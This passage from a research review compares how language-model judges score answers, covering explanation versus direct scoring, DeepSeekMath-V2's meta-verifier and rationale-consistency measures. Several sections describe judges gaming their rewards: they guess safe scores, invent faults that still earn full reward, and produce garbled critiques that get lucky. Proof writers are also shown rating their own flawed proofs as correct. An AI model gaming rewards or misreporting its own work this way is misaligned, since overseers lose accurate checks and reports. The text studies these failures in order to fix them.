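Neither case clearly covers factual claims. Rahman and colleagues trained and tested only on mathematics, where a judge can recalculate a doubtful result. If a judge has learned that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, it will reject answers that say 1989 and reward those that repeat its mistake. That error lowers the judge's test score by a few points, but in reinforcement learning it trains the policy to give the wrong date.

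## Scoring with and without an explanation: a study of score distributions

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each score, and its user has to turn those probabilities into a single number. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the choice of method can determine whether written explanations help or hurt. They prompted language models to act as judges, without further training. In one condition, the judge wrote a short explanation before giving a score. In the other, it was a direct judge and gave only the score.

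### Two ways to read a score

The usual reading is the most likely score, which is what the model writes if it always picks its likeliest next token. The alternative is the average, where each score counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a direct judge rates two reasoning steps for hallucination, with 1 meaning none, and assigns these invented probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Average score |
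|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.10 |
| Step B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1 | 2.60 |

The steps tie at 1 under the first reading, which uses the most likely score. The average for step A is 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 2.10, and the average for step B is 2.60. The judge assigns a 35% chance that step B deserves a 4 or 5, compared with 15% for step A, but the most likely score does not reflect this difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that this reading necessarily loses information, because many different distributions share the same most likely score.

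An average loses some information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both average 3, although only the second gives any probability to a severe hallucination. Wang and colleagues tried a risk-averse average, which lowers an answer's quality score according to how far the probabilities spread below the average. On a hallucination scale, the equivalent is to add the spread above the average, which would give steps A and B scores of about 3.05 and 3.73. Without explanations, the risk-averse average raised accuracy on one test only slightly, from 79.3% to 79.9% for a small judge and from 88.0% to 88.4% for a large one.

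### Which judges did better

The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and three smaller models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which its developers had already trained for evaluation. They rated the quality of answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Each test item paired two answers to the same request, one of which people had marked as better. A judge earned one point for scoring that answer higher and half a point for a tie. RewardBench supplied 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and MT-Bench supplied 1,132 pairs of chatbot answers on which all the human raters agreed.

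The table gives the percentage of points earned when the judge scored each answer separately.

| Judge and test | Explanation, most likely score | Direct, most likely score | Explanation, average | Direct, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 81.9 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Llama, RewardBench | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama, MT-Bench | 74.9 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
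| Mistral, RewardBench | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 59.5 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus, RewardBench | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Prometheus, MT-Bench | 72.5 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 81.6 |

Wang and colleagues found that dropping the explanation raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench by 6.6 points when they used the average of the score distribution, but by only 2.6 points when they used the most likely score. Across the four judges on RewardBench, the mean gains were 6.5 and 1.4 points, respectively.

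How the score is taken from the distribution can change which format does better. With the most likely score, Llama did better on MT-Bench when it explained first, but with the average it did better without an explanation. GPT-4o showed the same reversal on RewardBench. The published example in HaluSearch shows whole-number scores, so Cheng and colleagues may have used the most likely score. If they did so throughout, they may have underestimated their score-only judge.

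Wang and colleagues also had the judges score both answers in a single prompt. Across both ways of scoring, the four parts of RewardBench, and MT-Bench, the direct judges won 30 of the 40 comparisons based on averages. Support for averaging is broader, since it beat taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, and *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that it usually does better.

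The direct judges' 30 wins include all eight comparisons on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and programming. This is surprising because critiques helped GenRM and GenPRM most on this kind of material. One likely reason for the difference is the prompt, which asked for a "short explanation" and listed seven qualities to consider, including creativity and level of detail. A judge can write such an explanation by praising a solution's clarity, without checking any calculations. GenRM's training critiques, by contrast, went through each solution line by line.

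### Narrower distributions

Explanations narrowed the score distributions in all 12 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report. For RewardBench answers scored separately, the typical standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.31 points on the nine-point scale for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.48 for Llama.

Under the proposed account, a judge starts out uncertain but commits to one line of reasoning as it writes its explanation. If the judge first writes that an answer is thorough, its score has to fit that description. The score probabilities then reflect how well each score matches the explanation rather than how uncertain the judge was before writing it. Averaging the scores weighted by these probabilities adds little, because nearly all the probability is on one score.

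The tied pairs show how much the lost spread affected accuracy. When the direct Llama judge used its most likely score, it tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. Its average scores were 69% accurate on those same pairs, 19 points above the 50% that ties give. This should add about 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points to its overall accuracy, close to the actual gain of 7.1. When Llama explained first, it tied on 27% of pairs, and its average scores were only 60% accurate on them, which should add 2.7 points. The explanation had removed much of the information that could have distinguished the tied answers.

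Lost spread cannot fully account for the worse results with explanations, though. GPT-4o's distributions narrowed more than Llama's, yet explaining first lowered its RewardBench result by only 0.6 points and raised its MT-Bench result by 0.4. Llama also did worse on RewardBench with explanations when Wang and colleagues used the most likely score, where spread doesn't matter. Some of the small models' explanations were probably wrong or irrelevant.

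The size of the scale also matters. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, explaining first gave higher averages than not explaining, by 0.7 points on RewardBench and 1.9 on MT-Bench. Llama still did better without explanations, but the gap on RewardBench shrank from 6.6 points to 3.4. On a finer scale, a judge's scores can reflect a slight preference even when its distribution is narrow. Liu, James and colleagues found that the best range of scores varied with the judge and the test, so a result from one scale may not hold on others.

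### Confident and wrong

A judge can pick the right answer more often and still give worse probabilities. A common measure of error in those probabilities is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge's choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 1, its average squared error is 0.40. If it always gives 0.6, the error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, even though its choices are the same.

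When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the better of two MT-Bench answers, it became overconfident if it explained first. Explaining raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3% but also raised its squared error from 0.101 to 0.136. The error measure covers a larger set of pairs than the accuracy figure, including some on which people disagreed, and confident verdicts added the most error on those pairs. ThinkPRM, whose probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, has a similar problem after training.

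The narrower distributions still contain some information about uncertainty. On pairs with several human ratings, GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated weakly with human disagreement, at 0.21 with explanations and 0.24 without. For Llama, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.14. Narrow distributions may therefore understate uncertainty on all pairs and still be somewhat wider on the difficult ones. If so, a user could correct part of the overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities against a set of labelled examples.

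### An exception for choosing between two answers

Explanations usually helped when the judge had to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring them. With averaged verdicts on RewardBench, Llama's accuracy was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without one. The difference was larger for Prometheus, whose accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without explanations, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Results for GPT-4o were mixed, with explanations improving its accuracy on MT-Bench but lowering it on RewardBench from 90.5% to 88.6%.

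Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a small model, so the reasoning it gains from writing an explanation outweighs the loss of spread in its scores. Prometheus did much better without an explanation when it scored both answers in one prompt, reaching 80.9% on MT-Bench. Writing the two scores may itself serve as a short intermediate step.

The main result is at best suggestive for judges of reasoning steps. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers used one prompt for each setting without trying to improve it. They also trained none of the judges for the task, and training can teach a judge what to check, as it did for GenPRM. Finally, the judges rated the general quality of whole answers, and slightly preferring one of two acceptable answers is different from deciding whether a step is false.

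### Tests that favour explanations

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) found that many judges become less consistent without explanations. The study gave 13 models pairs of answers to 650 questions and asked which answer was better, or whether they tied. Each model judged every pair in both orders. A verdict was inconsistent if swapping the order changed the outcome, for example if the judge chose whichever answer came first.

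On an easy set, whose answers came from models of very different ability, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent when they gave only a verdict. Llama 3.1 8B changed most in absolute terms, from 22.1% inconsistent pairs to 36.4%. On a hard set, where one model had written all the answers to each question, seven judges became less consistent and six improved. Qwen3-30B went from 41.3% inconsistent pairs to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3 improved from 46.7% to 34.9%.

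Feng and colleagues describe the damage as widespread on both sets, but on the hard set the split is nearly even. The hard set also better represents search and reinforcement learning, where a judge compares several answers from the same policy model. They also checked whether the answer a judge preferred in a direct comparison was the one it scored higher when rating each answer separately. Without explanations, this agreement fell for nine of the 13 judges on the easy set but rose for nine on the hard set.

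Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a judge that declared every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. Across the 13 models, however, the more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on questions with known labels, so consistency is some evidence of quality.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges applying different standards to different pairs. When a model wrote one set of criteria for a question and used it for every pair, the share of inconsistent verdicts on the hard set fell by 16.1%. Written text can therefore make a judge more consistent if the text stays the same, but writing a new explanation for each pair lets the judge's standards change.

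*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, November 2025) tested longer reasoning in judge models that read images as well as text. The judges chose the better of two responses on one criterion at a time, such as logical coherence or freedom from hallucination. The table gives their average agreement with human choices, with and without a thinking phase before the answer.

| Judge | Open-ended tasks: off | Open-ended tasks: on | Reasoning tasks: off | Reasoning tasks: on |
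|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Thinking helped both 8B judges, especially on reasoning tasks, and did little for the larger ones. The reasoning set has only 425 human judgements, so changes of two or three points there could be due to chance. The smaller Qwen model's 13.8-point gain is too large to be due to chance, but it compares two separately trained versions of the model. InternVL gives a cleaner comparison because thinking can be turned on and off in the same model. Its gain at 8B was 3.9 points.

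Xiong and colleagues told every judge to write a detailed justification before choosing, even with thinking "off". Their results therefore show the effect of adding more thinking before a justification, not the effect of reasoning compared with none. The consistency study has a related problem with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models and probably still reasoned before answering when the prompt forbade an explanation.

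### What would reconcile the results

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different tasks. The result in favour of direct judges came from scoring, while Feng and colleagues asked for a choice between two answers and used the written verdict, without averaging. When Wang and colleagues did the same on RewardBench, Llama's accuracy was 68.9% when it explained first and 58.9% without explanations. Llama also chose better when it explained first in the study by Feng and colleagues.

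Most of these findings can be explained if writing an explanation helps a judge reason but reduces the spread of its score distribution. When a judge scores answers one at a time and the user takes the average score, that spread is valuable, and a short explanation from a small model may add little useful reasoning. When the judge chooses between answers and the user takes the written verdict, the spread isn't used, so even modest reasoning helps. Large models gain less from explanations because they can do more of the comparison without writing it out.

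Findings still conflict on how explanations affect position bias. Wang and colleagues found that explanations made severe bias towards one position more common, but most judges in the consistency study became more sensitive to order without explanations. The two studies used different models, questions and measures. To settle the matter, researchers would need to have the same judges score the same answers and choose between them, with and without explanations, using both readings each time.

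This account gives another reason to expect little benefit from explanations when a reasoning step depends on a date the judge is unsure of. The judge's uncertainty is then the most useful information it can provide, and writing an explanation tends to remove that uncertainty.

### Can averaging over critiques restore the spread?

Wang and colleagues generated only one explanation per answer, always taking the likeliest next token. They therefore measured the uncertainty left after a particular explanation and missed the uncertainty about which explanation the judge would write. For a text *y*, a critique *c* and a score *r*, the variance of the score divides into these two parts:

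Var(r | y) = E[Var(r | c, y)] + Var(E[r | c, y]).

The first term is the average variance of the score for a given critique, and the second is the variance of the average score across critiques. Suppose a judge approves a step in 70% of its critiques, with an average score of 1.1, and finds a fault in the other 30%, with an average of 4.8. If the standard deviation after either kind of critique is 0.4, the first term is 0.16. The second is 0.7 × 0.3 × (4.8 − 1.1)² ≈ 2.87. About 95% of the variance is therefore between critiques, so the judge looks confident to a user who samples only one.

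Averaging over several critiques, as GenRM does, would recover only the part of the judge's doubt that leads to different critiques. How much this helps can depend heavily on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss judges spread their scores over much of a 10-point scale, while Qwen3 judges gave most solutions a score near 10. If a judge gives nearly everything a 10, averaging more of its scores will do little to separate good solutions from bad.

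Majority voting also gave uneven results when Xiong and colleagues ran each judge several times and took the majority choice on every criterion. The share of reasoning items on which OpenAI's o4-mini got every criterion right rose from 53.2% to 57.9%, and GPT-4o made similar gains, but other judges improved inconsistently or not at all. A majority vote also discards the size of the majority, which an average would keep.

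On grade-school problems, GenRM's critiques helped only once they were averaged. This may be because averaging recovers lost spread in the scores, but averaging also corrects occasional mistakes in the critiques, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The judge's uncertainty may also be recoverable from a single critique. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a small linear model to estimate, from a reasoning judge's internal activations, how likely its verdict is to be right. The judge needs no further training. The estimates also generalized well to tests the linear model had not been trained on, so the activations seem to contain some information about the judge's uncertainty even when the final score does not reflect it.

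## DeepSeekMath-V2 and preference judges: correct scores with invented faults

A critique-based judge can give the right score but justify it with a fault that does not exist. Step 1 of the Berlin Wall answer correctly dates the Moon landing to 1969 but wrongly dates the fall of the Wall to 1991. Suppose a judge objects that the Moon landing took place in 1972 and gives the step a 5, the score for certain hallucination. The score is right because the step contains a false date. But anyone who acts on the critique will replace the correct date with a false one and leave the real error in place.

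Most training methods count a correct score with invented faults as a success because they compare only the score with a label. A judge that outputs only a score can't mislead readers in this way, but its score may have an equally bad basis.

### How a score reward lets invented faults through

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and also judges them. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so the training depends on the judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how mathematicians first graded model-written proofs of contest problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The judge then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. If *s* is the expert's grade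 and *s′* is the judge's, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the output has the required format.

The reward formula does not depend on the faults listed in a critique. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because step 7 skips a case. A critique with an invented error in step 3 and a predicted score of 0.5 earns the full reward of 1. A critique that correctly identifies the skipped case but describes it as fatal, with a predicted score of 0, earns 0.5, so training will favour the critique with the invented error.

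A judge can also get a high reward by guessing. If it always predicts 0.5, it receives at least 0.5 on every proof, and two-thirds on average if the three grades are equally common. The loophole for invented faults applies only to flawed proofs, because marking down a sound proof for an invented fault lowers the judge's reward.

### A second judge for the critiques

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the judge's critiques. The experts checked whether each fault existed and whether the faults justified the predicted grade, and again gave 0, 0.5 or 1. The team trained a second judge, called a meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. Its rating, R_meta, then became part of the first judge's reward:

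R = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

In the example, the critique with the invented error now earns 1 × 0 = 0. If the meta-verifier gives 0.5 to the critique that found the skipped case but exaggerated its importance, that critique earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because the terms are multiplied, a high score for either the grade or the critique cannot make up for a zero on the other.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. But the judge was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so the average would also rise if the judge had learned to invent faults that the meta-verifier fails to recognize as false. Expert ratings of the new critiques would be stronger evidence that the critiques improved.

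The meta-verifier's training has the same loophole. The meta-verifier writes an assessment of the critique before rating it, but its reward depends only on the format and on how close the rating is to the expert's, so nothing in the training ensures that its reasons are true. Invented objections do less harm in its assessments because only the rating affects the first judge's reward.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

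As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so the team automated the labelling. The judge writes several critiques of each new proof. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier runs several checks, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof gets a grade of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

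This rule can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. In the ScalePRM example, where each check had a 40% chance of spotting an error, a majority of 16 checks caught it only 14% of the time, but at least two of the 16 would spot it 99.7% of the time. If two valid critiques are enough, the label would therefore reflect nearly every such error, provided the meta-verifier confirms the critiques that found it. The rule depends heavily on the meta-verifier, because a few invented faults that pass its check are enough to mark a sound proof as flawed.

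In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks. But the meta-verifier reviews only the faults that some critique has named, so if every critique misses an error, the proof gets a 1 and the next judge learns to accept such errors.

### Models that grade their own proofs

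When DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer had to produce a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The writer's reward therefore includes honest self-assessment: the proof's grade counts for 76%, and the quality of the self-assessment, again R_score · R_meta, counts for 24%. A writer that produces a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it rates it as worthless and gives accurate reasons, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

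After this training, the writer could rank its own proofs usefully. When it wrote 32 proofs for each problem and chose the one it had rated highest, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. The team's own judge provided those scores, so they don't rule out a bias that the writer and the judge share.

Running the check separately doesn't fully remove the bias. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, first used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws and approved too many proofs, so *QED* switched to a more independent check.

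Revision can make the problem worse. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a model revised its proofs using feedback from a second copy of itself. Some of the final proofs were still flawed, but the grader judged them largely correct. The paper suggests this happens because repeated revision removes only the faults the grader can detect.

### What later work on proofs found

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. Recent models judged 888 proofs that experts had annotated in full. When only the verdict counted, the models correctly rejected an average of 57% of the invalid proofs. When the reasons and the location of the error also had to match the experts' notes, the figure fell by 12.3 points to 45%. So roughly one in five correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. For GPT-5.5 at its highest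 reasoning setting, the share was one in four.

Not all of these are invented faults, since a critique can name a real but minor slip and miss the fatal one. The grader was another language model, but it had the experts' notes and agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Grading with such notes is easier than what DeepSeek's meta-verifier does, which is to decide without them whether a fault exists.

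Kong and colleagues also trained the same model with two different rewards. It rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when the reward covered only the verdict, and 72.1% when the reward also covered the reasons. This suggests that checking the reasons can improve verdicts, although it did not for DeepSeekMath-V2. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs.

Both rewards also made the judge too strict. Its acceptance rate for valid proofs fell from 76% before training to about 66% afterwards, then rose to 81% when the team added repaired, correct proofs to the training data. GPT-5.5 was also too strict. In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, it treated conventional omissions, harmless notation and the like as serious errors. A meta-verifier that only checked whether a fault exists might approve such critiques, so DeepSeek's experts also rated whether the faults justified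 the grade.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found that a verdict-only reward can damage critiques more obviously. Some garbled critiques reached the correct verdict by luck and earned the reward, and the judge then produced more repeated phrases, loops and abrupt conclusions. In the failures the team inspected, severe deterioration often followed within 5 to 10 training updates. The team added a language model that cancels the reward when it detects such text. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so it still lets through a well-written critique with an invented fault.

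*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to judges of images. It got its best results by having the judge mark faults with boxes on the image instead of describing them in words, and by training the verdict and the explanation with separate objectives instead of a combined reward. For written reasoning, the judge could similarly give the number of the faulty step, which a program can compare with an expert's label.

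NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which reached the gold-medal threshold with 30 of 42 points, used only part of DeepSeek's method. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept most of the reward design for training a proof writer but gave self-assessment zero weight. They used meta-verification to produce about 52,000 of the 415,000 examples in their fine-tuning set.

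To decide when to stop searching, their system asked two models for eight judgements each and accepted a proof only if all 16 gave full marks. The team tested this rule on 300 proofs, using three models from other companies as the reference. The rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 12 full marks out of 16 accepted 25.4% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 30.9% of the correct ones. The strict rule made sense for their search, where the system could still revise a rejected proof, but it would make a poor general-purpose judge.

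One of the accepted proofs was wrong even though three NVIDIA models had given it full marks in all 24 judgements. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its result. In the competition, both the system's judges and the outside models overrated two proofs that the official graders gave one point each. Meta-verification cannot correct errors of this kind, because the judges have named no fault for it to review.

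Automatic grading can also overrate proofs on average. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a DeepSeek model graded each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for a set of hard olympiad problems 64 times. The mean score was 73.8, which is 11.9 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule gave 57.7, or 4.2 points below it.

### Early gains from critiques on preference data

Preference judges, which choose the better of two answers, have a similar problem. The first studies of critiques in this setting measured only whether the judge chose correctly. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote a critique of each answer, and a classifier judge scored the answer and critique together. When training data were scarce, one high-quality critique helped about as much as 40 ordinary preference pairs.

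The benefit of critiques depended on the judge's starting model. With a small Llama model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0%. With the strongest starting model, which had already been trained further on preferences, critiques lowered accuracy on four of the five test sets, whichever of the six models wrote them.

Later in 2024, Yu and colleagues introduced Critic-RM, which trained the judge on critiques it had written itself. It improved accuracy by 3.7 to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges. The method kept critiques whose scores agreed with the human preference, so a critique that gave the wrong reasons could still pass the filter. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Critic-RM's critiques as mainly a by-product of the reward.

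### Preference labels reward lucky guesses

A preference judge chooses between only two answers, so it can be right by luck, as GenRM's critique writer could. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving factual accuracy. One of two answers about the French Revolution blamed it mainly on Louis XVI's weakness, which the human rater marked as historically inaccurate. The judge missed this error and rated both answers factually correct, but it still chose the right answer because it preferred that answer's structure.

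To see how common this is, the team compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences with written reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters for 44%.

Luck could explain most of Gemini's figure. Gemini chose the wrong answer in about 18% of pairs. If all these mistakes were coin-toss guesses, it would also have guessed right in about 18% of pairs, which is 22% of its correct choices. The other four percentage points could come from shortcuts, such as preferring tidy formatting, or from sound critiques that differed from the human's.

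Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the mismatch is extremely rare in mathematics, where guessing a final answer is hard. This seems too optimistic as a general claim, because the ProcessBench experts often found wrong steps in older models' solutions that had correct answers.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, linked judges' wrong reasons to failures in later training. They compared two judges with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%). The first judge gave reasons that didn't match the reference for 59% of its correct choices, and the second did so for 40%. A policy model trained with the first judge eventually collapsed, while one trained with the second kept improving.

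Two judges are too few to establish that the reasons caused the difference. The reference reasons are also questionable, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled them and then checked whether each judge's reasons matched. When the team tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it had by far the best result, with 5.6% mismatches, but some of that lead may come from agreement with its own style of reasoning.

### Measuring rationale consistency

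Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used reasons written by people as the reference. They had GPT-5 break each human explanation in HelpSteer3 into separate points and kept the examples with three to seven of them. The judge under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before it chooses an answer. A language model then matches these to the human points, using each reason and each point at most once, and scores every match from 0 to 1. The rationale consistency of one example is

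(total score of the matches) / (number of human points),

and a judge's overall figure is the average over all examples.

In one example, the user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human rater made four points. The first response leaves out the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly preferred the second response. o3 matched three of the four points, for a consistency of 0.75, while o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised the second response's emoji and its headings, one of which gave the length as under 100 characters, but did not check the length.

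The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 chose the right answer about equally often, o3-mini's figure was almost half of o3's. Replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the results.

A judge can score low without inventing faults. It may list true points that the human rater left out, and if it gives five reasons, it cannot score above 5/7 on an example with seven human points. The paper calls making the right choice for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that conceals its goals during training. The experiments show that judges take shortcuts, but they don't test for concealment.

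Training on preference labels alone made the reasons worse. Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues found a similar decline for a 14-billion-parameter judge, whose mismatch rate on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter judge fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

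### Training on human critiques

Both teams that used human explanations as a reference also trained judges on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the right choice by a reward for matching the human reasons. This raised consistency to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above the untrained model. Average accuracy on two other test sets was 4 to 6 points higher than after training on labels alone. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to make choices that contradicted its own critique, so a good critique does not guarantee a matching verdict.

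In January 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the human critiques. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether critiques were sound with 73% accuracy unaided, and 92% when it compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 49% unaided and 86% with the comparison. The sample is small, but the large gaps suggest that an untrained meta-verifier with no reference critique would be unreliable for open-ended requests.

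Since human critiques are scarce, the team trained a model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one, and used its predictions on pairs that had only labels. They kept updating this model as the judge's critiques changed. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy over seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the final average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%. The method made each training step 26% slower.

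Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, compared these methods in October 2026 on one mixture of 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. Their own method learns to write a checklist of points that a good critique of each pair should make. If a critique gets *m* of them right, leaves out *u* and misstates *e*, its reward for quality is

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Three correct points, one omission and one misstatement give 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. The table shows average accuracy over seven test sets for two starting models.

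| Training method | Pairs used | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Preference labels only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Matching human reasons (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Similarity to human critiques (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two earlier methods did no better, or barely better, than training on labels alone. But the first can use only pairs with human critiques, and it nearly matched label-only training while using a fifth of the data. EnGRICH's lead depends on extending the checklists to the other 48,000 pairs. When the team used the checklists only on pairs with human critiques, the Gemma judge's average fell to 67.4%, the same as with labels alone.

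EnGRICH's reward for quality also cut the share of the Gemma judge's correct choices that came with unreliable critiques, from 25.8% to 17.1%.

The formula also does little to discourage invented faults, because it counts only points on the checklist. A critique that covers them all and then adds a fictitious fault still gets a perfect score. Similarly, the reward for matching human reasons accounts for their order but doesn't penalize false ones at the end of the list. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is better suited to this problem because it checks whether the faults named in a critique exist.

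### Does a score-only judge avoid the problem?

A judge that outputs only a score can't write a critique with invented faults, but its score can still rest on bad reasons. It learns from the same labels, so any shortcut that predicts them earns the same reward as sound judgement. Lai and colleagues point out that such judges may learn to favour features such as length or formatting. Without a critique to read, a user is less likely to notice this.

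Test results give some support to this concern. RM-Bench tests whether judges can detect subtle errors without being misled by style. In the comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, two classifier judges scored only 55% to 61% on the mathematics and code parts of RM-Bench. A 14-billion-parameter critique-based judge trained on labels alone scored 93% on mathematics and 78% on code. The judges also differ in their starting models and training data, so format is only one possible cause of the gap. On the seven test sets used by Wang, Wang and colleagues, however, 8-billion-parameter classifier judges did better than 7-billion-parameter critique-based ones.

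The harm an invented fault does depends on how the critique is used. HaluSearch chooses between sentences using only the score, so a false critique with the right score does no harm. In GenPRM's revision experiments, the policy model rewrote its solution from the critique, so an invented fault could have led it to change a correct step. An invented fault could also mislead a person who reads the critique to find the error. DeepSeekMath-V2's results are consistent with this, since better critiques did not change the accuracy of its grades.

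A tester can look for bad reasons for a score without reading a critique, by editing the text and scoring it again. If a judge gives step 1 of the Berlin Wall answer a 5 because of the false date, changing 1991 to 1989 should lower the score to 1, while changing only the wording should leave it at 5. The same test is useful for critique-based judges, because the score may not depend on the critique, even when the critique is accurate.

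## FG-PRM and source checking: hallucinations that need outside knowledge

Changing 1991 to 1989 in the Berlin Wall answer is a useful test of a judge, but passing it requires knowledge of when the Wall fell. Most of the experiments so far don't show how often judges have such knowledge, because they used mathematics or counted only final answers. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) measured factual faults separately from other kinds. Its judges are small classifiers that write no critiques, and it compared them with models that are now old. The study is still useful for distinguishing between faults that a judge can learn to catch from examples and those it needs prior knowledge to catch.

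### Six types of fault

Li and colleagues divide hallucinations in reasoning steps into six types. The examples are theirs, slightly shortened.

| Type | What is wrong with the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | It misstates information from the question | You gave away 2 of your 5 apples, but the step says 3 |
| Logical inconsistency | It contradicts an earlier step | After "there are 7 days in a week", the step multiplies 6 days by 24 hours |
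| Instruction inconsistency | It ignores what the user asked for | The user wants 25 ÷ 100 as a fraction, and the model answers 0.25 |
| Calculation error | It gets a calculation wrong | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | It contradicts a known fact | The capital of Australia is Sydney |
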